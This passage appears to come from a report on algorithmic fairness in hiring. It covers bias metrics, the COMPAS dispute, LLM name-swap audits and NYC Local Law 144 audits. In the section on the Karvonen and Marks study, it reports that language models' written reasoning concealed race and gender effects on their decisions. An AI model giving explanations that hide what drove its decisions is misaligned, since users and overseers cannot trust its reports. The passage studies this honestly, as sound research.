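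Deleting the model takes away what the company gained from the unlawful data, which a fine may not do. If Everalbum had deleted only the photos, it could have kept selling the technology built with them. Deletion is much harder to apply to a large general-purpose model, where the unlawful data might be a tiny part of the training set and thousands of other businesses might depend on the product. Regulators could ask for unlearning instead, but the methods are still unreliable. Deletion also comes too late if the company has released the model's weights, because others will have copies.

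### Whether assessments change designs

There is little good evidence on whether impact assessments lead to safer systems. Companies rarely publish them, so outsiders can't see which features a company changed or dropped as a result. Counting completed assessments doesn't help, because a company can fill in the form after making every important decision.

*Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (2008), by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, compares two US government departments that planned to put radio chips in travel documents. The same law required both to assess the effects on privacy. The Department of Homeland Security examined them much more seriously than the State Department. The researchers attributed this partly to Homeland Security's privacy office, which had expertise and influence inside the department. Two cases can't prove much, but they suggest that the people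 doing the assessment matter more than the form.

The legal scholar Ari Waldman is more pessimistic about companies. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), he argues that paperwork such as impact assessments often becomes a symbol of compliance that replaces real protection. This worry is reasonable for the hiring program. If the chain has already signed the contract and announced a launch date, its privacy officer will find it very hard to argue for a different product. An assessment probably has the best chance of changing something if the chain does it before choosing a supplier.

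### Inferences about groups

Some critics think privacy law protects the wrong thing, because it gives individuals rights over their own data, while a model uses data about some people to draw conclusions about others. Linnet Taylor, Luciano Floridi and Bart van der Sloot collected arguments of this kind in *Group Privacy* (2017). Suppose the chain lawfully trains its program on the records of current employees, and the program learns that people who live more than an hour away tend to leave sooner. It then marks Maria down for her address. Her data wasn't in the training set, so she had no chance to object, and the employees who could have objected had little reason to.

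Defenders of the current law can reply that the GDPR applies when the chain scores Maria, because the chain is then processing her own data. She can ask to see her data, the restrictions on automated decisions protect her, and the chain's impact assessment should already have considered people in her position. The EDPB similarly distinguishes an anonymous model from the personal data a deployer feeds into it, which the GDPR still covers.

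This is a good answer for Maria, but it doesn't cover every use of the same pattern. The chain could stop advertising jobs in distant towns without processing any resident's data, and the people who never saw the advertisement would have no decision to challenge. Discrimination law might help if the towns differed by race, but living far from a shop isn't a protected characteristic. The best chance to catch the problem would be the impact assessment for the original training, which did use personal data, if someone thought to ask what the chain might later do with the results.

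## How bias is measured

The simplest bias audit needs only each applicant's group and whether the program passed them. If it passes 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the impact ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. The ratio is easy to calculate, but an auditor who has only the ratio can't tell whether the program misjudges women or whether fewer of the women who applied were qualified.

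### The four-fifths rule and chance

The four-fifths rule (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024) sets its threshold at 0.8, so this result just passes. The rule does not account for how many people applied, so it can give a very different result from a test of statistical significance, which estimates how often random selection would produce a gap at least as large.

| Men passed | Women passed | Impact ratio | Four-fifths rule | Chance of such a gap from random selection |
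|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.6 | Fails | About 65% |
| 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.8 | Just passes | About 20% |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,500 of 10,000 | 0.9 | Passes | Under one in a billion |
| 1,500 of 3,000 | 1,080 of 3,000 | 0.72 | Fails | Under one in a billion |

The result for 20 applicants fails the rule, but the sample is too small to prove much. The result for 20,000 applicants passes, although chance can't plausibly explain the disparity. The retail chain's program, in the last row, fails the rule and has a disparity that chance can't plausibly explain.

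Small samples often fail the four-fifths rule by chance. If a program gave every applicant a 50% chance of passing, a group of ten men and ten women would still produce a ratio below 0.8 about 56% of the time. An early statistical study, *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule*, showed that the rule can lead to large errors in both directions. Significance tests, by contrast, flag trivial gaps when the sample is big enough. With 100,000 applicants in each group, chance would hardly ever produce rates as far apart as 50% and 49%, but few people would call that gap serious. An auditor should therefore report the rates and the numbers of applicants along with the ratio.

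Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, point out that the rule isn't the legal definition of discrimination and that courts have generally refused to treat it as decisive. The regulation allows smaller differences to count if they are significant "in both statistical and practical terms". The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission plans to rescind its guidelines containing the rule, according to the National Law Review. But the ratio will probably survive, since New York City's audit law requires it.

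### When fairness criteria conflict

Equal selection rates are only one idea of fairness, usually called demographic parity or statistical parity. Other criteria also use information about who was actually qualified:

- Equal error rates mean that the program makes mistakes equally often in each group. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of qualified applicants it rejects, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unqualified applicants it passes.
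- Equal predictive value means that a pass is equally good evidence in each group. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of passed applicants who are qualified.

Calibration is similar to equal predictive value but stricter. It requires that, at every score, people from different groups are equally likely to be qualified.

All of these sound reasonable, but a program usually can't satisfy them together. Suppose a group has *N* applicants and a share *p* of them, the base rate, are qualified. The program passes *pN*(1 − FNR) qualified applicants. For each of those, it also passes (1 − PPV)/PPV unqualified ones, by the definition of PPV. Multiplying the two gives the number of unqualified applicants who pass, and dividing by (1 − *p*)*N*, the number of unqualified applicants, gives the false positive rate:

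FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows that if two groups have the same positive predictive value and false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

Suppose a program screens two groups of 1,000 applicants each. The base rate of qualified applicants is 50% in the first group and 20% in the second, and the program has a positive predictive value of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 for both. In the first group, it passes 400 of the 500 qualified applicants and 100 of the 500 unqualified ones, so the false positive rate is 20%. In the second, it passes 160 of the 200 qualified applicants and 40 of the 800 unqualified ones, so the false positive rate is 5%. The selection rates are 50% and 20%, so the impact ratio is only 0.4.

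The supplier could aim for equal error rates instead. At a false positive rate of 20%, the program would pass 160 unqualified people from the second group as well as the 160 qualified ones. Only half of the applicants it passed from that group would then be qualified, compared with 80% from the other. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the program never makes a mistake.

### The COMPAS dispute

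Chouldechova was responding to a dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. The figures below come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which counted scores of 5 or more as higher risk.

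| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Labelled higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Labelled low risk, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those labelled higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants because those who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to be labeled higher risk. Northpointe, COMPAS's maker, replied that the label was about equally accurate for both groups. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also rejected the accusation in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, and Chouldechova reports that they found the scores well calibrated.

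Both sides calculated roughly correctly but used different criteria, and COMPAS could not have met both with base rates of 51% and 39%. Making the labels exactly equal in predictive value would have strengthened ProPublica's complaint. If the positive predictive value had been 61% for both groups and the false negative rates had stayed the same, the false positive rates would have been about 49% and 22%.

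The theorem doesn't settle whether COMPAS was fair. It takes the base rates as given, and ProPublica counted new arrests, which aren't the same as new crimes. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, part of the gap in base rates comes from bias, and a well-calibrated score will reproduce it. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, also found that ProPublica had applied its cut-off date incorrectly, which raised the overall reoffending rate in its data from 36.2% to 45.1%. The predictive values in the table are therefore too high, but the mistake barely affected the error rates that ProPublica criticised.

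### Replies to the theorem

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result at about the same time, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends this work. It cites a proof that any two of demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration conflict when base rates differ, then analyses every finite checklist of fairness criteria. Few people dispute the mathematics, but there is disagreement about how much it matters.

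One reply is that approximate equality is enough. If the base rates in the hiring example were 50% and 45%, the false positive rates would be 20% and about 16%, a gap many people would accept. *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023) shows that if a small margin of error is allowed, a large set of models can roughly equalise both error rates and the predictive value, even when base rates differ moderately. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes experiments on 18 real datasets in which the practical trade-off was often smaller than the theorem implies. Accepting approximate equality works well when base rates differ moderately, but it helps little when they are 50% and 20%.

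A developer can also give up one criterion deliberately. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a calibrated score for two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. Lowering the cut-off for the second group to 0.30 brings its false positive rate to 26.9%, level with the first group's, and its false negative rate to 26.6%. Two people with the same score can then get different decisions because of their group, which may be unlawful in hiring.

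Another reply is that base rates can change, because people may study, train or avoid crime partly in response to how they expect a system to treat them. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) proves that when people respond to the rule, some rules can achieve both equal error rates and equal predictive value. By Chouldechova's identity, an imperfect rule can do this only if it makes the groups' base rates equal. That might be possible for a well-publicised policy, but most of the chain's applicants do not know how the program scores them.

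Whoever measures bias has to decide which error matters most. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false positive rates for detention, because a false positive means detaining someone who would not have offended. It suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, and calibration for a clinical score that a doctor interprets.

The chain's program is closest to the screening test, since the harm occurs when a qualified woman's file never reaches a recruiter. The chain doesn't know which rejected applicants were qualified. It could interview a random sample of them to find out, at some cost, but most employers use selection rates instead.

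### Changing only the name

Auditors can also get around the missing information by giving the program two applicants with identical qualifications. They copy a CV and change only the name, so if the program treats the two versions differently, qualifications can't be the reason. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan made this method famous in 2003 by testing human employers with invented applicants, and researchers now use it on language models.

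In early tests of this kind, a simple instruction not to discriminate seemed to remove most of the bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, checked whether this held in more realistic conditions. They gave language models real CVs from the information technology sector, changed the names to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and asked whether to interview the person. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias.

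Karvonen and Marks found that, with a plain prompt, the four open models they tested had racial gaps in interview rates of less than two percentage points. They then added a real company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking these commercial models to reason step by step removed the gaps, but they returned when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

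Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language from Meta's careers page caused the gap, but the gap was about the same after they deleted it. The models' written reasoning didn't reveal the bias. In 63 cases where changing the name reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, its explanation never mentioned race or gender.

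Removing the names would not have eliminated the bias. When Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous CVs, the models favoured people connected to historically Black colleges. Colleges also differ in other ways, such as prestige, but a correction designed to remove only the influence of race reduced the gap, which suggests that race accounted for much of it.

These experiments covered one occupation, mostly left out detailed job descriptions, and used models that are now old. Karvonen and Marks mention a much larger study by Jiafu An and colleagues that included job descriptions and found gaps of only one or two points. The size of the bias in any particular product is therefore uncertain. Even with newer models, a result from a simple prompt may not carry over to the longer prompt an employer uses.

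### Smaller effects in newer models

In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on hiring, lending and medical triage. They wrote synthetic profiles with no demographic content and gave each one six kinds of name, suggesting a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. Three of Anthropic's Claude models and Meta's small open model Llama 3.1 8B made 7,909 decisions in total. The researchers repeated identical requests so they wouldn't mistake random variation in the scores for bias.

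Morla and colleagues tested 34 combinations of model, task and prompt style. For each one, they shuffled the group labels within each profile thousands of times and checked how often the shuffled data had differences between group averages as large as the real ones. Four combinations, all in hiring, still showed statistically significant differences after a correction for running many tests. White men had the lowest average score in each of the four, by 1.4 to 2.7 points on a 100-point scale.

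Only one of the 34 failed the four-fifths rule. In that case, Claude Sonnet advanced 50% of the profiles with white men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names, an impact ratio of 0.77. The hiring test used 24 profiles, so this is weak evidence about any real employer. Morla and colleagues also warn that names suggest social class as well as race, and that five names per group are too few to separate the effect of a group from the effect of particular names.

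Both studies found the opposite of the bias most people would expect, so auditors have good reason to test for differences in either direction. However, the newer evidence isn't completely consistent. Under one prompt, another Claude model gave Black men its lowest average, with the widest gap in the study, although that result narrowly missed statistical significance.

Some audits assign the group label to the AI agent instead of the applicant. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 play characters of different races, gender identities and political views, then choose between two reasonable actions in everyday situations. They collected 506 situations in which the groups chose differently. For example, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose formal channels such as an online booking form 39.9% of the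 time, compared with 57.4% for white, Black and Asian characters. These differences could matter if a company uses such characters to predict what customers want.

The 506 cases don't measure how common such stereotypes are, because the researchers were searching for them. They tried 804 pairings of an activity with a type of group, and rewrote a situation up to three times if it produced no significant difference. With that many attempts, chance alone would probably produce no more than about 150 cases, so most of the differences seem to be real.

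### Correcting a biased program

Deleting sex and race from the data may not remove bias, because other details can stand in for them. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes an audit that replaces the protected details and close substitutes in each person's record with those of the advantaged group, then scores the record again. If the decision changes, the program flags it for human review. On a census dataset in which a high income represented getting the job, reviewing the top 5% of decisions found 55% of the people whom those details had harmed.

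That figure makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because Barach defined a harmed person as someone whose decision changed in the same test. The more useful finding is that correcting the flagged decisions raised the impact ratio substantially, but not to the four-fifths threshold, because apparently legitimate inputs such as education and working hours were still correlated with the protected groups.

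Developers can try to reduce bias at several stages. Before training, they can give more weight to under-represented groups or resample the data. During training, they can penalise the model for differences between groups. After training, they can change how scores become decisions. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) gives a method for this last stage that makes the most accurate decisions possible while keeping predictive values equal across groups. The method assumes calibrated scores, but if the scores are wrong by at most 3 percentage points, the predictive values will differ by at most 6 percentage points.

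Karvonen and Marks reduced bias by changing their language models' activations, the long lists of numbers that represent text inside a model. They compared the average activations for text about Black and white people, and for text about men and women, to find the direction in which each pair differed. While the model read a CV, they shifted its activations to the midpoint along those directions. The gaps usually fell below 1 percentage point and always stayed below 2.5. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points, depending on the model. This method worked better than the written warnings, but it requires access to the model's internals, which a supplier that rents a closed model doesn't have.

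### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Correcting a model's bias may not make it less accurate. Two models can be right equally often but wrong about different people, so one may reject far fewer qualified women than the other. To find such a model, the supplier might train 200 versions with different inputs and settings, discard any that predict job performance noticeably worse than the best one, and compare the impact ratios of the rest. If a version that ignores employment gaps is just as accurate and passes 47% of men and 42% of women, its ratio is 0.89, and the supplier would struggle to justify keeping the version with a ratio of 0.72.

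*The Possibility of Fairness* found large sets of nearly fair models, which suggests that a search like this will often find a fairer version. But the supplier should test the version it picks on new applicants, since the best of 200 results is partly luck. It should also say what it means by "accurate". If the program learned from managers who seldom hired women as supervisors, the most accurate version is the one that best imitates those managers. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that no fairer version exists, because the supplier may not have searched hard.

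### Making a system look fair

A company can get a good result in many ways without changing its program. The COMPAS dispute showed how much the result depends on the criterion. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), which evaluates corrections in eight fields, warns that studies reporting a single measure can hide the trade-off that matters most to users. It therefore reports demographic parity and error rates in every field.

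The choice of data can be just as misleading. The same paper describes work by Sariola and colleagues, who found that resampling hiring data to equalise the base rates seemed to produce parity on the usual measures. When they used data from an audit study to measure bias, they still found a disparity of about 10%. A supplier could also test its program with short, tidy prompts and sell it to employers who use long ones.

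Checking sex and race separately can completely hide a disparity. Suppose equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women apply, and the program passes 50% of the Black men and white women but 30% of the Black women and white men. Men and women both have a selection rate of 40%, and so do Black and white applicants. An auditor who checks sex and race separately will report a ratio of 1.0 for each, but the ratio of the lowest to the highest selection rate across the four groups is 0.6.

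Statistical mistakes can also make a system look biased when it isn't. In an early draft of AgentFairBench, Morla and colleagues compared the gap between the highest and lowest of six group scores with the gap between two runs of the same request. The first gap was about 2.4 times as large, which they took as evidence of substantial disparity. But the highest and lowest of six random numbers are usually further apart than two random numbers are, so the expected ratio is 2.25 with bell-curve noise and no bias.

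The best protection is to choose the groups, measures and thresholds before seeing the results, and to disclose any later change. Morla and colleagues wrote down a plan but later changed which results counted towards their correction for multiple tests. They reported that four combinations showed an effect under the new plan, compared with six under the original wording and three under a stricter correction. Suppliers of hiring software have rarely been so open. Barach cites an earlier review of their fairness claims, which found that the evidence was limited and that customers couldn't compare it across products.

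## What New York City's mandatory bias audits showed

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required some employers to measure the results of their hiring software by sex and race and post the figures online. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring tools, whose sellers had rarely disclosed this kind of evidence. The law doesn't set a standard that the figures must meet. Three evaluations of the audits and the city's enforcement have found serious gaps in both.

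### What an employer has to do

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to help assess people who have applied for a job or are being considered for promotion. The job must be based at least partly at an office in the city, or be remote but attached to one. Screening counts as an employment decision, so the law can apply to a program that only chooses which CVs a recruiter reads. It doesn't apply to a program that searches a CV database for people to invite to apply, because those people haven't applied.

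Suppose the retail chain wants to use its screening program for jobs in New York. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the city's official guidance, sets out the steps:

1. The chain gets an audit from an independent auditor, who can't have helped build or use the program or have a financial interest in the chain or the supplier. Each audit is valid for one year.
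2. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. If the program gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.
3. The chain posts a summary on its website. This includes the rates, the ratios, the number of applicants in each group, the number whose group is unknown, the source of the data and the date the chain began using the program.
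4. At least ten business days before using the program, the chain tells applicants who live in the city that it will do so and which qualifications or characteristics the program assesses.

The notice must also explain how to request a reasonable accommodation under other laws, such as disability laws, but applicants have no general right to have a person assess them instead. A single notice on the chain's careers page is enough.

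Fines under the law range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law doesn't specify whether a violation means one system, one applicant or one job advertisement, so the possible total is unclear.

The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so the chain could publish its ratio of 0.72 for women, which is below the four-fifths threshold, and continue using the program. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, and the department refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

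### Employers decide whether the law applies

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, a tool does this only when the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

The law can therefore require an audit of a program at one company but not at another. If the chain gives the program's score a weight of 40% and two other criteria 30% each, the program needs an audit. If the chain gives the score and an interview 40% each, the program doesn't need one, provided the score never overrules a recruiter. Applicants can't see the weights, and many managers have probably never written them down.

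In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues tested how much an applicant could find out. In October and November 2023, they had 155 Cornell University students look for audit reports and notices from 391 employers. The students searched each company's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages for up to 30 minutes. They didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

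The final count was 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice. These counts are probably slightly low, since a follow-up survey found two reports that the students had missed. The sample consists largely of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to shops or restaurants.

The low count doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that theirs fall outside the definition. Of the 26 employers that answered the survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell which of the others were required to. This is a serious defect in a law that depends on public scrutiny, because an employer with nothing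 to report looks the same as one hiding a bad result.

### What the published audits contained

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and position. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted one.

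At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. This is compatible with the Cornell study's finding that only nine of 386 published ratios, about 2%, were that low, because each audit contains many ratios. The 386 came from 13 distinct reports, or about 30 each. If low ratios occurred at random at the Cornell rate, about half of all reports with 30 ratios would contain at least one.

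The 53% figure is weak evidence that half the tools discriminate, because the more groups an auditor compares, the more likely it is that at least one has a low ratio by chance. All the low ratios came from comparing groups by race, or by race and sex together, and none by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group had a rate less than four-fifths that of a white group. The other sets had no clear pattern.

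The posted audits could also make the tools on the market look better than they are. In interviews for a companion study to the Cornell research, people in the audit industry said that many tools, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several audit firms had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Before the Cornell search began, one employer had removed a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though the reason is not publicly known.

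Even a published ratio may reveal little about the employer that posts it. The city lets companies pool their data with others that use the same tool, and an employer using the tool for the first time can rely entirely on other companies' results. Gerchick and colleagues found that different employers, including JetBlue and Pfizer, had posted identical results for tools from the vendor HireVue. The researchers usually couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report.

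The law allows audits to use artificial test data when there are too few real results, and 16% of the reports relied on it. The city sets no standards for such data. Some auditors generated the scores at random, which will give large groups similar results regardless of how the tool treats real applicants. In another case, the test data produced equal selection rates for every group. These audits provide almost no evidence about whether the tools are biased.

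For tools that give scores, auditing against the median is another weakness, because employers rarely use the median as their cut-off. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. An audit that followed the rules exactly would report a ratio of 1.0. But if the employer interviews only the top 200, and they include 140 men and 60 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.43.

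### How far missing data could move a ratio

The most common problem was missing information about applicants. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some of the people the tool had assessed, and in several, these people far outnumbered those whose race and sex were known. The city prohibits auditors from inferring the missing information, for example from a person's name.

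Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the unknown applicants could matter. Suppose *a* people are known to belong to a group, the tool selected *s* of them, and *x* other applicants are of unknown group. If all the unknown applicants belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie between two extremes:

*s* / (*a* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*)

The lower limit is the selection rate if the tool rejected every unknown applicant, and the upper limit is the rate if it selected them all. Dividing each limit by the selection rate of the most selected group gives a range for the impact ratio.

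If a tool selected 40 of 100 women and 50% of men, the audit would report a ratio of 0.8. But if another 50 applicants didn't state their sex, the women's rate could be as low as 40/150, or 26.7%, and as high as 90/150, or 60%. Dividing by the men's 50% gives a ratio between 0.53 and 1.2, where anything above 1 means the tool selected women more often than men.

Both extremes are very unlikely because they require all 50 people to be women and the tool to reject or select every one of them. If each had the same 40% chance of selection as the other women, the probability of 50 rejections would be less than one in 100 billion. If the 50 instead included 25 women, in line with the equal numbers of known men and women, the ratio could range only from 0.64, with all 25 rejected, to 1.04, with all 25 selected.

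In the published audits, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8 if all the missing applicants came from one group. That falls to 28% if the missing applicants are distributed among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones. Neither figure estimates how many tools fail the four-fifths rule. The second assumption is less extreme but may also be wrong, because people who decline to state their race or sex could differ from those who do. In either case, an audit that reports only a single ratio, such as 0.8, leaves out a lot of uncertainty.

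### How the city enforced the law

The third evaluation, published in December 2025 by the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. Auditors interviewed officials, made test complaints and rechecked the department's reviews. They judged the enforcement "ineffective", according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

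Enforcement relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Complaints were extremely rare, probably because few applicants know when a program has rejected them.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The state auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations, involving matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and the way companies posted their results. Some of these might have an innocent explanation, and the comparison doesn't cover companies that published no audit. The department did not use its formal workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, though it could have done both.

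Timko and Schmidt describe the city's response in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Both write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and produced the duplicated HireVue results. The department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer complaint instructions, staff training, better tracking, and closer checks of the audits, with technical help.

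The department refused to research why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or investigate all the potential violations the auditors had identified. Its claim about widespread violations is unconvincing because the department has hardly looked for them. Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it does.

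The city took a tougher approach in 2026 under a new commissioner, Samuel Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. It advises companies to list any automated hiring tools they use. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. It is too early to say how much of this effort will go into hiring audits.

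### Whether publication is enough

Supporters of the law can argue that the city doesn't need to set a limit on disparity. Applicants can avoid employers whose audits show large disparities, and employers that dislike the publicity can choose a fairer tool, which gives suppliers a reason to build one.

There is some evidence that the law has changed what employers do. One company told the Cornell researchers that it had stopped using automated hiring tools for New York jobs because of the law, though it still used them elsewhere. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to help by making employers measure their tools' results and discuss whether they need the tools at all. This could help even if no applicant ever reads a report. However, dropping a tool doesn't necessarily reduce discrimination, because the recruiters who replace it may be more biased.

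The benefit to applicants is much less plausible. Trained students often clicked through 17 or more pages without finding a document. None of the reports they did find explained enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Suppose Maria finds the chain's report and understands that 0.72 is a poor result for women. She still doesn't know whether the chain's recruiters would do better, and she can't insist that they assess her. Her only sure way to avoid the program is not to apply, which means giving up the chance of a job.

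The publication requirement may also deter companies with bad results from complying, while those with good results have good reason to publish. If the chain posts its ratio of 0.72, it gives a rejected applicant's lawyer evidence. If it posts nothing, it risks a fine only if the city finds out and can show that the law applied. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, assuming one violation a day, and note that a discrimination case can cost much more.

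### Proposed repairs

The most useful change would be to stop letting employers decide whether the law covers their tools. Wright and colleagues would apply the law to any system that turns information about job seekers into a simple score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. Some employers would then have to audit tools that hardly affect their decisions, but the city could check coverage by looking at the software, without reconstructing how each manager decided.

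Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations, several of which would make violations easier to spot. Employers would register an audit with the city before using a tool, and the city would keep all audits in one public place in a machine-readable format. Old audits would stay available. Some companies had posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the earlier results.

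Other recommendations would give auditors more access to the tool and have them report how missing data could change the ratios. Auditors would also measure disparities at the cut-offs employers actually use, and examine characteristics the law leaves out, such as age, disability and pregnancy. They would follow published guidelines when giving an overall verdict, because some auditors already declare that a tool has "passed" without a common standard for what this means.

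The Cornell researchers also suggest setting a minimum impact ratio, even if the number is somewhat arbitrary. A minimum would give the audits real consequences, but it would need a minimum sample size or a significance test to avoid punishing employers for chance results. It would also give employers another reason to claim that their tools aren't covered, so the city should first fix the definition of which tools are covered.

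Two more ideas from the Cornell study address the weaknesses of publication. Employers could report the same figures for their human reviewers, so that Maria could compare them with 0.72. A safe harbour, which would give companies that publish honestly some protection from liability, could make it less risky to disclose bad results. Lawmakers would have to limit that protection carefully, or it would take away the legal claims of the people the audit was supposed to help.

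## Anti-discrimination law for automated decisions

New York City makes some employers publish their hiring software's results, but whether those results are legal depends on other laws. The main federal one is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits employment discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It doesn't mention algorithms, but it covers an employer's decisions however the employer makes them, so if the retail chain's program rejects Maria, that counts as the chain's decision.

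### Intent and effect

The chain would be liable for disparate treatment, or intentional discrimination, if it told the supplier to make the program score women lower. Most biased programs contain no such instruction. The chain's program can disadvantage women through its training data and its penalty for employment gaps, even if nobody at either company intended it.

Disparate impact law covers this situation. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a power company required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black applicants more often, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The Supreme Court held that a lack of discriminatory intent didn't make them lawful, and Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991.

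A disparate impact case now has three steps. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on law, sets them out:

1. The plaintiff must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. An unbalanced workforce isn't enough. Women rejected by the chain could point to the program's lower pass rate for women.
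2. The chain must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". It could try to prove that recruits with higher scores became better supervisors.
3. If the chain succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an equally effective practice with less disparate impact that the chain refuses to adopt.

Software makes the second step harder than it looks, because a program that accurately imitates past managers may still predict poorly who would do the job well. The third step may become easier, because the supplier can search many versions of its program for a less discriminatory one, whereas Duke Power could hardly have tried out 200 intelligence tests. If the version that ignores employment gaps is equally accurate and has an impact ratio of 0.89, the plaintiffs have a strong argument, but they would probably need a court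 order to get the data.

### How federal agencies dropped disparate impact

Until 2025, federal agencies said that existing discrimination law applied to software, for example in the Justice Department's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, also published guidance on disparate impact from AI. It later deleted this guidance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

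President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on 23 April 2025, directing the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using the disparate impact theory. In a passage quoted by the Justice Department, the order says the doctrine creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination where groups' outcomes differ in certain circumstances. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that both agencies then dropped the theory. The law firm Jackson Lewis notes that the EEOC also decided to halt its disparate impact investigations. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own rules for organisations that receive federal money.

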